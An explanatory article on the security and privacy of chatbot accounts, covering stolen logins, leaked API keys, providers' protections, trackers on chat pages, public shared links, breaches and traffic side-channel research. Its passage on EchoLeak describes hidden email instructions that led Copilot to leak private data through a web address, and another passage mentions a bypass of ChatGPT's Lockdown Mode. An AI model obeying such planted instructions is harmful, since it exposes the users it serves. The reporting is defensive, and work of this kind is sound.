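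OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), which announced stronger sign-in protection, warns that an account can "sit at the center of connected tools and workflows". Ryan Anschutz, who leads IBM's incident response team in North America, told IT Brew (2026) that an intruder can stay in a company's chatbot account and watch what the company is trying to develop.

Many thieves probably just want free computing. Okta, which sells sign-in software, describes a trade in stolen AI accounts and mentions a software architect who received a surprise bill for $25,000. A buyer who wants cheap answers may never open the owner's old chats, but the owner has no way of knowing whether the buyer has opened them.

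### How each credential works and fails

A password proves that someone knows a secret the server can check. Thieves get passwords through fake login pages, through leaks from other sites where people used the same password, or by guessing weak ones. The security company KELA found the password "Chatgpt999" in 11 stolen OpenAI logins with ten different email addresses. Microsoft recorded 7,000 password attacks per second in 2024. A unique password limits the damage to one site, and a second factor can stop a thief who has only the password.

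A one-time code usually provides that second factor. It shows that the person signing in has a particular phone or can open a particular mailbox. An authenticator app computes the code from the time and a secret it shares with the server. Other codes arrive by text message. A code soon expires, but a fake login page can pass it to the real site within seconds. Microsoft therefore calls text messages and code-based apps "phishable" and is phasing out codes sent by text message for personal accounts.

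According to Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account*, Claude users sign in through Google or with a link sent by email, and can't set a password. Anyone who can read a user's email can therefore request a link and open their Claude account.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys made for one website, as Google's *Manage passkeys in Chrome* explains. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in her password manager. When she signs in, the site sends a new random challenge. She unlocks her device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. A fake site can't get a usable signature, because the device won't use the real site's passkey there. A thief who copied the public key from the website couldn't sign in with it.

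Passkeys protect less well against people at home. Google's *Sign in with a passkey instead of a password* warns that anyone who can unlock a device with a passkey on it can get into the account, even after the owner has signed out. A husband who knows his wife's phone code may need nothing else to get into her account. Passkeys can also lose their benefit if older sign-in methods still work. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user with a passkey can still choose "Try another method" and enter a password, so a thief can try the password too.

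After a user signs in, the server gives her browser a session token so that she does not have to sign in again for every message. The server treats anyone who presents the token as her, so someone who copies it can use her account without her password, one-time code or passkey. Attackers usually steal tokens with malware. Forgetting to sign out of a library computer has a similar effect, because the next person can use the account.

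The main limits on a stolen token are its expiry date and remote sign-out. A Claude web session lasts 28 days, but Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* explains that activity on the site renews it. A thief who came back every few weeks could presumably keep the session alive until somebody ended it. Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can make everyone, including active users, sign in again after as little as one day, according to Anthropic's *Configuring session security settings*. A newer technique, device-bound session credentials, ties a token to the machine that received it. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website must also add support.

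An API key identifies a customer's software to the provider. The software sends the key with every request, and no person is there to enter a second factor, so anyone who has the key can use the model at the customer's expense. The key doesn't normally give access to the customer's ChatGPT history, but it may give access to files the customer's software has stored through the API. Developers leak keys by publishing them in code, building them into apps or giving them to untrustworthy tools. They can reduce the damage by limiting what a key can do, capping spending, accepting requests only from known IP addresses and replacing keys regularly.

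### Logins stolen by malware

An infostealer is a malicious program that copies saved passwords, session tokens and files from an infected computer. Criminals sell the stolen data in bundles called logs. One victim in Okta's data had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. The security company Flashpoint recorded 7.4 million infected devices in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*.

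In February 2025, a seller using the name "emirking" offered more than 20 million OpenAI logins on a criminal forum, which suggested that OpenAI had been breached. KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025) compared the seller's free sample of 30 logins with KELA's collection of data stolen by infostealer malware. All 30 were already in the collection, from 14 sources and several families of malware that had infected the victims' machines between October 2023 and July 2024. That pattern would be unlikely if the logins had been copied from OpenAI's own database.

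The seller chose the 30 logins in the sample, so they can't show where the other 20 million came from or whether they existed. But a seller who had really broken into OpenAI would have had strong reason to include proof of the break-in.

What a victim should do also depends on whether the provider was breached or her own device was infected. After a breach, the provider can cancel everyone's sessions and require new passwords. If her device is infected, the provider may not know, and the malware can copy a new password as soon as she types it, so she should change her password from a clean device.

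Security companies' counts of stolen chatbot logins differ widely.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KELA | Compromised accounts it collected in 2024 | More than 3 million for OpenAI; 174,000 for Gemini |
| IBM | ChatGPT credentials seen for sale on the dark web in 2025 | More than 300,000 |
| SOCRadar | Records in infostealer logs from 2025 | More than 3.1 million for OpenAI |
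| Okta | Tokens in one batch of logs from 5,871 machines, released in August 2026 | 561 for Claude, on 404 machines |

SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) gives a total for stolen chatbot logins about ten times that in IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) for the same year. They could both be right, because IBM counted what it saw on sale, while SOCRadar counted records, and the same login can appear in several logs. SOCRadar reports 3.1 million records for OpenAI alone but describes the total for all platforms as just over 3 million accounts, so its records must overlap. These companies sell protection against such theft, and none of their totals shows how many accounts thieves opened.

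Okta explains its method in the most detail. Its researchers searched for the distinctive patterns of session tokens in a batch of logs that criminals had released free on the messaging service Telegram. About 7 per cent of the machines in the logs had a Claude token, and 164 of the 561 tokens had not expired. The researchers also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. An unexpired token may still fail if the owner has signed out, and Okta doesn't report trying any.

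Okta concludes that most of the infected machines had AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google tokens, which were on 4,144 of the machines. Google uses one sign-on for all its services, so a Google token may well give access to Gemini chats, but it isn't evidence that the user has any.

Some AI assistants run on the user's own computer, where an infostealer can steal much more than a login. According to OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), malware stole settings, keys and memory logs from one such assistant, OpenClaw, in February 2026.

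### API keys in public code

The security company GitGuardian scans the changes that programmers publish on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81 per cent more than in 2024. About 113,000 were keys for the Chinese provider DeepSeek.

Part of the increase comes from better searching. GitGuardian uses a separate detector for each service's keys, and it added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. Some keys it would once have filed as "generic" now count as AI keys. The total also includes keys for search tools and other services that developers connect to a model, so it isn't a count of chatbot keys alone.

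Leaked secrets can remain usable for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked. Leaked OpenAI keys may stop working sooner, because OpenAI immediately disables any it finds on the public internet or inside an app in an app store.

Careful organisations leak keys too. In July 2025, Krebs on Security reported that Marko Elez had leaked an API key for xAI. Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency and had access to sensitive databases at the US Social Security Administration.

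AI coding tools made the problem worse for a while. Over 2025, 3.2 per cent of published code changes written with Claude Code's help exposed a secret, compared with 1.5 per cent of all changes. For much of the year, Claude Code's changes were also about twice as long as other people's, so each one had more chances to expose a secret. The gap had closed by December, and GitGuardian suggests that better models helped.

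If someone else obtains an API key, the owner's most likely loss is money, but people who use the owner's app may also lose privacy because the key could open files they uploaded. These users never see the key, so they can't protect it. Staff departures are another risk. According to xAI's *FAQ*, a person's API keys stay with the team after an administrator removes that person. A former employee who kept a copy of a key could presumably keep using it until someone replaced the key.

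### What the main providers offer

The table covers personal accounts in late 2026. "None stated" means that the provider's sign-in help doesn't mention the feature.

| Provider | Second factor | Passkey | Session list and remote sign-out | Login alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | App, push notification, text message or passkey | Yes | Yes; signing out everywhere can take 30 minutes | With Advanced Account Security |
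| Anthropic (Claude) | None of its own stated; depends on Google or the mailbox | None stated | Yes; signing out everywhere is immediate | None stated |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For unusual sign-ins |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For unusual logins on Facebook or Instagram |
| xAI (Grok) | None of its own stated; X offers one | None stated | None stated | None stated |

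Users of Claude and Grok can still protect themselves well by securing the account they sign in with. Grok users who sign in through X, for example, can turn on the two-factor authentication that X's *About account security* recommends. According to Meta, one login can cover Facebook, Instagram and Meta AI. Someone who enters her password on a fake Instagram login page could therefore give an attacker access to her chatbot conversations too.

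OpenAI offers the strictest option, Advanced Account Security. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that it is also open to free users. The option requires at least two passkeys or hardware keys and turns off passwords, emailed codes and text messages. It also shortens sessions, emails the user about each login and excludes their chats from training.

The added security makes an account harder to recover. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that support staff can't restore access in the usual ways. The user needs one of the recovery keys she saved when she signed up, and then has to wait 48 hours. If she loses those keys and her passkeys, she may lose the account. The tradeoff is reasonable for a journalist with sources to protect, but less so for someone who regularly loses phones.

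Turning on a second factor doesn't sign out anyone who is already in the account, according to OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)*. A user whose account has been compromised should therefore change the password first, which OpenAI says ends all current sessions within 30 minutes, and then add the second factor.

The session lists also have gaps. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* says the list leaves out connected apps and sessions in the command-line version of Codex, the company's programming tool. Claude Code's tokens have their own settings page. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* advises anyone who finds a strange session to end it and consider changing their password, but Claude accounts don't have passwords, so it is more useful to secure the mailbox or Google account.

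If a thief changes the email address on a Grok account and the owner can't prove her identity, xAI's support staff can delete the account so that she can sign up again. This should keep the thief out, but the owner loses her conversations.

### One hour in a stolen account

Suppose the vet from Aldermere has used ChatGPT for three years and starts about 20 chats a week. An infostealer copies her session token, and a thief uses it to get into her account. Half an hour later, she notices an unfamiliar session and signs out everywhere. OpenAI takes another 30 minutes to end all her sessions, so the thief has access for an hour.

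| What the thief can reach | All chats kept | Chats deleted after three months | Only temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | About 3,120 | About 260 | None |
| Saved memories | All | All, unless she deleted them separately | None from these chats |
| Files in the Library | All | All, unless she deleted them separately | Any she saved there |
| Connected mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she connected one |
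| Name, email address and billing details | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At one chat a minute, the thief could read only 60 in the hour, but a program could probably copy the text of 3,120. At perhaps 10 kilobytes each, that is about 31 megabytes. If the vet has kept every chat, she should assume that the thief has them all.

Deleting chats once they are three months old removes about 92 per cent of them. This protects her from a thief sooner than from a court, because a deleted chat disappears from her account before it is erased from OpenAI's servers. However, the remaining 260 chats are likely to include the ones that could hurt her most now, such as those about her treatment or the sale of her share in the practice. She would also have to keep deleting old chats by hand. If she told ChatGPT about the lymphoma two years ago and it saved a memory, a thief could still read the diagnosis there after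 she deleted the chat.

If she has used only temporary chats, the thief who logs in to her account finds almost nothing to read. OpenAI may still have the text on its servers, but the thief can't see it by logging in. Malware on the infected laptop that records the screen or keyboard can still capture a temporary chat while she types it.

She can't erase what the thief copied, and ending the session may not remove all of the thief's access. Her OpenAI login also works on the company's API platform, so the thief may have created an API key there that remains valid until she deletes it. She should check for new keys, unfamiliar connected apps and changes to her sign-in methods.

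### Employers, parents and shared logins

The administrators of a ChatGPT business account can read members' content and control their accounts. Employees have few ways to check whether an administrator has done either. ChatGPT's session list shows only logins, and it isn't available for accounts linked to an organisation's sign-in system.

Using a work email address for a personal account can reveal the account to the employer and can also give the employer access to it. Claude login links are sent by email, so an employer that took over a former employee's mailbox could open a personal Claude account registered to it, although doing so might well be illegal. The former employee may also be locked out.

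Parents get much less access than employers. A parent with a linked ChatGPT account receives safety alerts, can manage certain settings for the teenager, and can unlink the accounts at any time. When OpenAI introduced these controls in September 2025, it said that parents would not be able to read their children's conversations, but a parent who knows the passcode to the teenager's phone can read the whole history. The alerts could save a life, but they could also expose a teenager who had been describing violence by the parent who receives them.

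Couples and small firms sometimes share one subscription to save money. Everyone who signs in can read all the chats, and the chatbot may store one person's facts as memories and use them in another person's conversation. A session list shows devices, so it won't show which of two people used the family laptop. If police obtain a warrant for the account, they may receive the prompts of everyone who shared it, all under the name of the person who pays. After a separation or a resignation, the remaining owner needs to change the password, sign out every session and remove the other person's passkeys.

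### Connected mailboxes and files

To connect a mailbox, the user signs in to her email service and agrees to let the chatbot read her messages. The email service then gives the chatbot's provider an access token, and usually a longer-lived token for getting new ones. The provider never sees her email password, and the email service can limit the permission to reading. But the permission generally continues until she or one of the companies withdraws it.

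If a user has connected her email to ChatGPT, a second factor on her mailbox doesn't protect it from someone who breaks into her ChatGPT account. The thief can ask the chatbot to find her tax returns, and the provider will use the permission she gave it to search her email. Changing her ChatGPT password locks the thief out, but it doesn't necessarily cancel the connection. To make sure it's cancelled, she has to check the list of connected apps in ChatGPT and the list of outside apps in her email account.

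Outsiders can sometimes exploit a chatbot's connection to a user's data without logging in. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for the chatbot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, the instructions could cause it to put private data into a web address. The employee's software then loaded the address, which sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it hadn't affected any customers. The broader problem remains because a chatbot that can read incoming mail will read text written by strangers.

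The safest connection is one that the user needs at the moment, limited to one folder where the service allows it, and removed afterwards.

### Secrets inside the chats

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot why her website can't reach its database, and pastes in a settings file that contains the database password. The password is now in her conversation history, and perhaps in a safety log and a backup. A thief who gets into her chatbot account can search for "password" and use what he finds to get at her customers' data.

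Few regular chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's British survey said they had shared something as sensitive as a password, but people may forget doing so or not notice a password in a long file. Evidence from other workplace tools suggests that people often share passwords and similar secrets. GitGuardian found that 28 per cent of the leaks it studied inside organisations began outside code, in places such as the messaging app Slack. People can paste text into a chatbot just as hurriedly.

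Coding assistants can pick up secrets without anyone pasting them, because they read files on the programmer's computer. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets among those that an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 machines, many of them automated build servers. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

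As with the code that Grok Build uploaded, deletion doesn't make an exposed password safe. The programmer has to change the password, which makes every old copy useless. Next time, she can type "PASSWORD" in place of the real one, and the chatbot will usually find the fault just as well.

### Using a chatbot without a name

An account links what a user types to her personal details. OpenAI holds the user's name, contact details and date of birth, along with payment records if she subscribes. A relay service can hide her email address from the provider. Apple's Hide My Email, for example, gives Anthropic a random address and forwards messages to her real one. Apple still knows whose address it is, and paying by card would give the provider a name.

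Chats held while logged out aren't tied to the user's account, but they can still be linked to her in other ways. OpenAI still receives her internet address and details of her browser, and it uses cookies to remember the preferences of people who aren't logged in. Two logged-out chats from the same browser may therefore be easy to connect. An internet provider can often tell the police which customer was using an address at a particular time. But a thief who later steals her password won't find these chats in her account.

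Some services relay questions from the user to the model's provider. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai removes the user's IP address before forwarding questions to several companies' models. The provider receives the request from DuckDuckGo, but DuckDuckGo handles both the address and the question, so the user has to trust it instead.

A standard called Oblivious HTTP uses two intermediaries, run by different companies, to separate a user's identity from her question. The first sees the user's IP address but receives the question in encrypted form. The second decrypts the question but sees only the first intermediary's address. This protection fails if the two companies compare their records.

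Paid services also have to check that a customer has paid. An anonymous token can prove this without revealing which customer is asking. The usual method is a blind signature, which David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. In the RSA version, the provider publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. They are chosen so that if you raise a number smaller than N to the power d, raise the result to the power e, and take the remainder after dividing by N, you get the original number back.

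A toy example uses N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7:

1. The user picks a random token, 5, and a random disguise, 2.
2. She multiplies the token by 2³, which gives 40, or 7 after removing 33. She sends 7 to the provider when she pays.
3. The provider signs it by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns this number.
4. She removes the disguise by dividing 28 by 2. The signature on her token is 14.
5. Later, without logging in, she sends 5 and 14. The provider computes 14³, which leaves 5, and so knows that it signed the token.

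The provider saw 7 and 28 when she paid, and 5 and 14 when she asked her question. Without knowing the disguise, it can't tell which payment the token came from, because a different disguise would have turned a different token into the same 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and record spent tokens so nobody can use one twice.

The token hides only the payment. If a user spends it from her home internet address a second after buying it, the provider can guess who she is, so she also needs an intermediary to hide her address. With tokens, she also loses a chat history that syncs across her devices, and the provider can't easily ban one abusive customer.

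None of these methods changes what she types or separates the messages in one conversation. Her job, town and illness can identify her as easily as they did in the de-identified chat. If she uploads the biopsy report, it probably includes her name and date of birth.

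## Leaks through trackers, shared links, databases and network traffic

Hiding a name from the provider or deleting chats from an account doesn't help if the text gets out some other way. A leak is a disclosure that no deletion, training or review setting controls. Chats have leaked through tracking code on the chatbot's page, links that users shared, and faults and break-ins at providers and their suppliers. The pattern of encrypted traffic can also reveal a chat's topic.

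### Trackers on the chat page

Most commercial websites load trackers, pieces of code from other companies that report what a visitor does. Some measure advertising, while others log errors or run the help window. A tracker's basic report contains the page's address and title and an identifier for the visitor. On a shop's website, that might reveal an interest in walking boots. A chatbot gives every conversation its own address and a title that summarises it, so the report can reveal the subject of the conversation. When researchers asked Grok about the first signs of Parkinson's disease, it titled the chat "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026).

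Researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, published results for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity in May 2026 as part of their LeakyLM project. In September, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) added Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral.

Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, describes tests run in Spain in May using health questions. The testers recorded traffic from the websites with Chrome's developer tools and from the apps with a modified Android phone. They tried ignoring, rejecting and accepting cookies, used guest, free and paid accounts, and shared some of the chats. They ran each combination only once, because pilot runs had always given the same result. This method captures what leaves the user's device, but not what one company's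 server later sends to another's.

All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and Oliveira and colleagues counted 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. The count of outside organisations includes Google's advertising and analytics services even when the chatbot is Google's own. Gemini was among the websites that passed on titles, which is less alarming if Google received them.

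The table covers the other five websites and Perplexity's app. The details come from MacSouverain, Cornelißen's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026) and the project's May results.

| Service | What it sent | Recipients | After the user rejects cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Chat address and title; on shared pages, also the latest prompt and a screenshot | Meta, TikTok, X and Google | Stops for the user's own chats, although the May results differ |
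| Perplexity | Chat address and email address; in the Android app, text that guests typed | Datadog (performance monitoring); Wingify (design testing) | Datadog still receives the address and email |
| Claude | Chat address and email address; chat identifier | Intercom (customer support); Datadog | Intercom continues, Datadog stops |
| Le Chat | Chat address, title and email address | Intercom | The user can't refuse |
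| ChatGPT | Chat identifier; in May, also the chat address and title for free accounts | Datadog; Google Analytics | In May, Google Analytics continued |

Grok disclosed the most. When a visitor opened a shared Grok chat and accepted cookies, TikTok received an image of the conversation. In the researchers' published example, the user asks about a biopsy and mentions that the doctor said "stage 2". The user who wrote the chat had no say in whether the visitor accepted cookies.

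While a user is logged in to Claude, her browser reports the page she is on to Intercom about every two minutes, even if she never opens the help window. She can't reject Intercom's cookies because Anthropic classes them as necessary. The researchers inferred from settings the page loads that Anthropic's servers are also set up to report her activity to 11 other services, including Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google, if she accepts all cookies. The same settings configure the software not to send Facebook the chat's title.

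Some services sent a *hashed* email address, a string of characters computed from the address. The same address always produces the same string, so an advertising company that already has a user's email address can compute the string and connect the chat to that user's existing profile.

### What a tracker could do with an address

The harm from leaking a chat's address depends on whether the address opens the chat. ChatGPT and Claude show a conversation only to its owner unless the owner shares it, so a tracker with the address still can't read the text. By default, anyone with a link to a Grok chat could read it, and Perplexity made all chats by logged-out users public. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner draws this distinction and criticises the May report for framing its findings too dramatically, since only Grok and some versions of Perplexity could have exposed the conversations themselves to trackers.

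That criticism is right about the addresses but weaker on titles, because a title can disclose an illness even if nobody opens the chat. Another test chat, on Claude, was titled "Mortgage affordability on $85k salary in NYC", although the researchers didn't see Claude send titles to trackers.

Nobody has shown that a tracking company read the chats. The researchers planted test links in Grok conversations, and visitors from 14 countries opened them 70 times over hours or days. This proves that someone, or more likely some company's software, followed the links, but not that the trackers did. A chatbot provider can also cause such visits, since Perplexity's own service repeatedly fetched the links planted in its chats, even when instructed not to in the prompt.

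### What rejecting cookies changes

Rijo reports that rejecting cookies left 80.8 per cent of the outside services active. This figure doesn't measure what data those services receive, and some may only log errors, so it doesn't establish that cookie banners are nearly useless. Cornelißen more usefully reports that trackers still collected data at four of the nine services after the user rejected cookies. Paying for a subscription made no clear difference.

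The evidence on Grok conflicts. In May, the project page listed Google Analytics as receiving chat titles whatever cookie choice the user made. MacSouverain reads the September paper as showing that rejecting cookies stops all of this traffic for a user's own chats on the website. Either xAI changed something or the researchers revised their finding.

Temporary chats may help more than cookie settings. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a separate study of 20 chatbots, found no content or identity reaching an outside company in any private session it recorded, although five of the chatbots still contacted outside companies. According to LeakyLM's FAQ, however, the disclosures happened in private mode too. The two teams tested different services in different ways, so using a temporary chat is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee privacy.

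Less famous chatbots can leak much more. *Tracking Conversations* used the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the full text of conversations to Microsoft through a tool that records what visitors do on a page. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that 13 of 25 general-purpose chatbots sent chat titles to a tracker, with Google and Meta receiving the most.

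### How the companies responded

The researchers wrote to xAI on 17 April 2026 and had received no answer by the time of the September paper. Grok's links were still public on 10 September. Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta on 3 April, three days after users filed a class action in the United States. The researchers don't claim credit for the change. OpenAI added a notice about outside trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August. The tests took place in May, so parts of the table may be out of date.

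The team also reported its findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the United Kingdom in April. Spain's authority asked in June for the matter to go before the European Data Protection Board, and European regulators were examining it by late September, according to *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (del Castillo, 2026). EU law normally requires consent before a website reads or stores tracking identifiers on someone's device. To avoid needing consent, a provider would have to argue that a help window nobody has opened is necessary for the service, which seems difficult.

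"Most users have no way of knowing this is happening," says Aniketh Girish, one of the researchers, in Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*. An ad blocker can stop the browser from contacting Meta directly, but it can't stop a chatbot company's server from passing on what the browser sent it.

### How a share button makes a public page

When a user presses "share" in ChatGPT, OpenAI copies the conversation so far to a new web page with a long, random address. Strangers are very unlikely to guess the address, but anyone who receives it can read the page without logging in and forward the link.

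All nine chatbots in the IMDEA study let people read shared conversations without logging in. Nine outside companies had trackers on those pages and could see the whole conversation.

Search engines discover pages mainly by following links. Once somebody posts the address of a shared chat on a public forum, a search engine can find the chat and list it. The provider can prevent this by adding a "noindex" instruction to the page's code, where the user never sees it. The main search engines obey this instruction.

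In 2025, OpenAI let users tick a box in ChatGPT's share window to make a chat "discoverable". Smaller text explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up about 4,500 shared chats. Some described mental illness, addiction or abuse in enough detail to identify the writer. OpenAI removed the box within a day or so. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. He said the company was working to get the pages out of search results.

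These users had ticked a box, so OpenAI could say they had agreed. But someone sending a chat to her sister might easily tick it without realising that the public could then find the page. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 chats from Grok, which had no such box. The users had pressed the share button, but xAI hadn't warned them that search engines could list the shared pages.

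Removing a page from Google's results doesn't remove copies elsewhere. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found the chats on the Internet Archive, which saves old versions of web pages. An archived copy can outlast the user's account and the provider's deletion schedule because the provider doesn't control the archive. Cornelißen notes that the problem recurred in July 2026, when shared Claude chats turned up in Google's results a year after the ChatGPT case.

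Users can withdraw shared links, but the limits vary by service. ChatGPT lists shared links in its settings and lets users delete them one at a time or all at once. Deleting a link doesn't remove the copy held by another user who has already continued the chat in their own account. On Grok, making a chat private doesn't disable a link shared earlier, which has to be revoked separately. Someone who shares a Perplexity chat from incognito mode can't unshare it after leaving that mode.

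### Faults and breaches since 2023

In the cases below, outsiders could reach users' data because of a fault or a break-in. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) is the source for the ChatGPT flaw of October 2026. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) is the source for the case of 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

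| Case | What was exposed | For how long | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Titles of strangers' chats; billing details of some subscribers | About nine hours for the billing details | Users |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over a million log entries, including chats and secret keys | Unknown; the logs began on 6 January, about three weeks before the discovery | Wiz, a security company |
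| Mixpanel, OpenAI's analytics supplier, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and rough locations of API customers | The thief kept a copy | Mixpanel |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | About 300 million messages from 25 million people | Unknown | An independent researcher |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Potentially every private chat in the account of someone who opened a malicious link | At least from 18 to 26 October | Parameter Labs, a security firm |
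| 302.ai, October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Unknown | Cybernews, a news and research site |

The March 2023 bug shows how users can receive each other's data without an attacker. ChatGPT's servers fetched users' details from a temporary store over shared connections, which returned answers in the order of the requests. If the software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the queue and went to the next user whose request used that connection. On 20 March, a change to the servers caused many more cancellations, and people began seeing strangers' chat titles in their sidebars.

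OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It later found that the bug might also have shown some users the first message of another person's new chat. For 1.2 per cent of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period, the bug could have revealed their name, email and billing address, and the type, last four digits and expiry date of their card. No training or deletion setting could have prevented this, though deleting a chat beforehand would presumably have kept its title from being shown.

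DeepSeek left a database open to the internet without a password, and Wiz found it within minutes of starting to examine the company's public systems. The database held logs, which were a separate copy from the history users saw, so deleting a chat might not have removed the exposed text. DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after Wiz got in touch. Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, thought that others had probably found it too because it was so easy to find.

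In the Mixpanel case, the thief broke into a company that OpenAI used to study how people used the website for its API. The break-in exposed no chats, passwords or API keys, because OpenAI hadn't sent Mixpanel any. Mixpanel detected the attack on 8 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach a day later. For more than two weeks, the thief could have sent convincing fake emails to API customers who had no reason to be suspicious. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

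Two of the 2026 cases involved companies that stand between users and the large providers. Chat & Ask AI is an app that passes questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its developer had misconfigured the database that stored users' conversations, and fixed it within hours of the researcher's report. At 302.ai, the exposed files came to 22.7 terabytes and included customer-support conversations about sex dolls. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, adds that they also included business documents. Tech Times UK reports that Cybernews didn't confirm any malicious access. A strict retention agreement between such a company and a model provider would not have prevented these leaks, because the exposed copy wasn't the provider's.

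The October 2026 flaw in ChatGPT let an attacker hide code in a preview inside a public shared chat. If a logged-in user opened the link, the code ran as though it were part of ChatGPT and could copy the user's private conversations or act in their account. Parameter Labs reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI rated it critical three days later and completed the repair on 26 October. Parameter Labs, which had tested the flaw only on its own accounts, received $5,000.

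*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes what may be the same flaw or a closely related one. It also involved previews, and it got around Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting meant to stop data from leaving. In September, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported another way into logged-in accounts. A flaw of this kind lets an attacker see much the same information as a stolen login would, so an empty history limits the damage in both cases.

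Except in the Mixpanel case, where a thief copied the data, nobody has publicly shown that criminals used these openings on a large scale. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers who find an open database usually tell the company and thieves don't, so the known cases probably make the problem look smaller than it is.

### Why encrypted replies still have a shape

The café owner from earlier has no access to a database, but can still see the size of each encrypted message. TLS adds a roughly fixed amount to the length of each message.

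This matters for chatbots because most of them send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. Suppose the answer to the woman with the biopsy report includes the words "You may have lymphoma". If the server sends "You", " may", " have", " lymph" and "oma" separately, someone watching the network can work out that the pieces are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 3 characters long, counting the spaces. Many phrases fit those lengths, but chatbots' replies are full of stock openings and familiar phrases, so the likely possibilities narrow as the sequence gets longer.

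In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Roy Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel trained language models to reconstruct a chatbot's replies from the lengths of the pieces in which they were sent. Their system accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of the replies and identified the topic of 55 per cent. OpenAI and the network company Cloudflare responded by adding padding, meaningless characters that disguise the length of each piece.

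The timing of a reply can also reveal information about a chat. Providers use shortcuts that let a model produce predictable text faster than surprising text, so the gaps between pieces of a reply depend on what the model is writing. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr used these gaps to tell medical chats from coding chats with more than 90 per cent precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language. Another 2024 study used only the total time a reply took, which depends on its length.

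### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested whether someone watching encrypted traffic could combine packet sizes and timings to identify conversations about one chosen subject, even when the provider sends several fragments together. They didn't try to recover the text.

Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They sent all of these to 28 models from the main providers, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained software to separate the money-laundering replies from the rest. The software often scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines how many of its flags were correct with how many of the money-laundering replies it found. It was less accurate on models from Google and Amazon, probably because their replies arrived in larger groups of fragments.

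The most quoted result is for a harder and more realistic case, with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about the target subject. The researchers report that, for many models, the software caught 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms.

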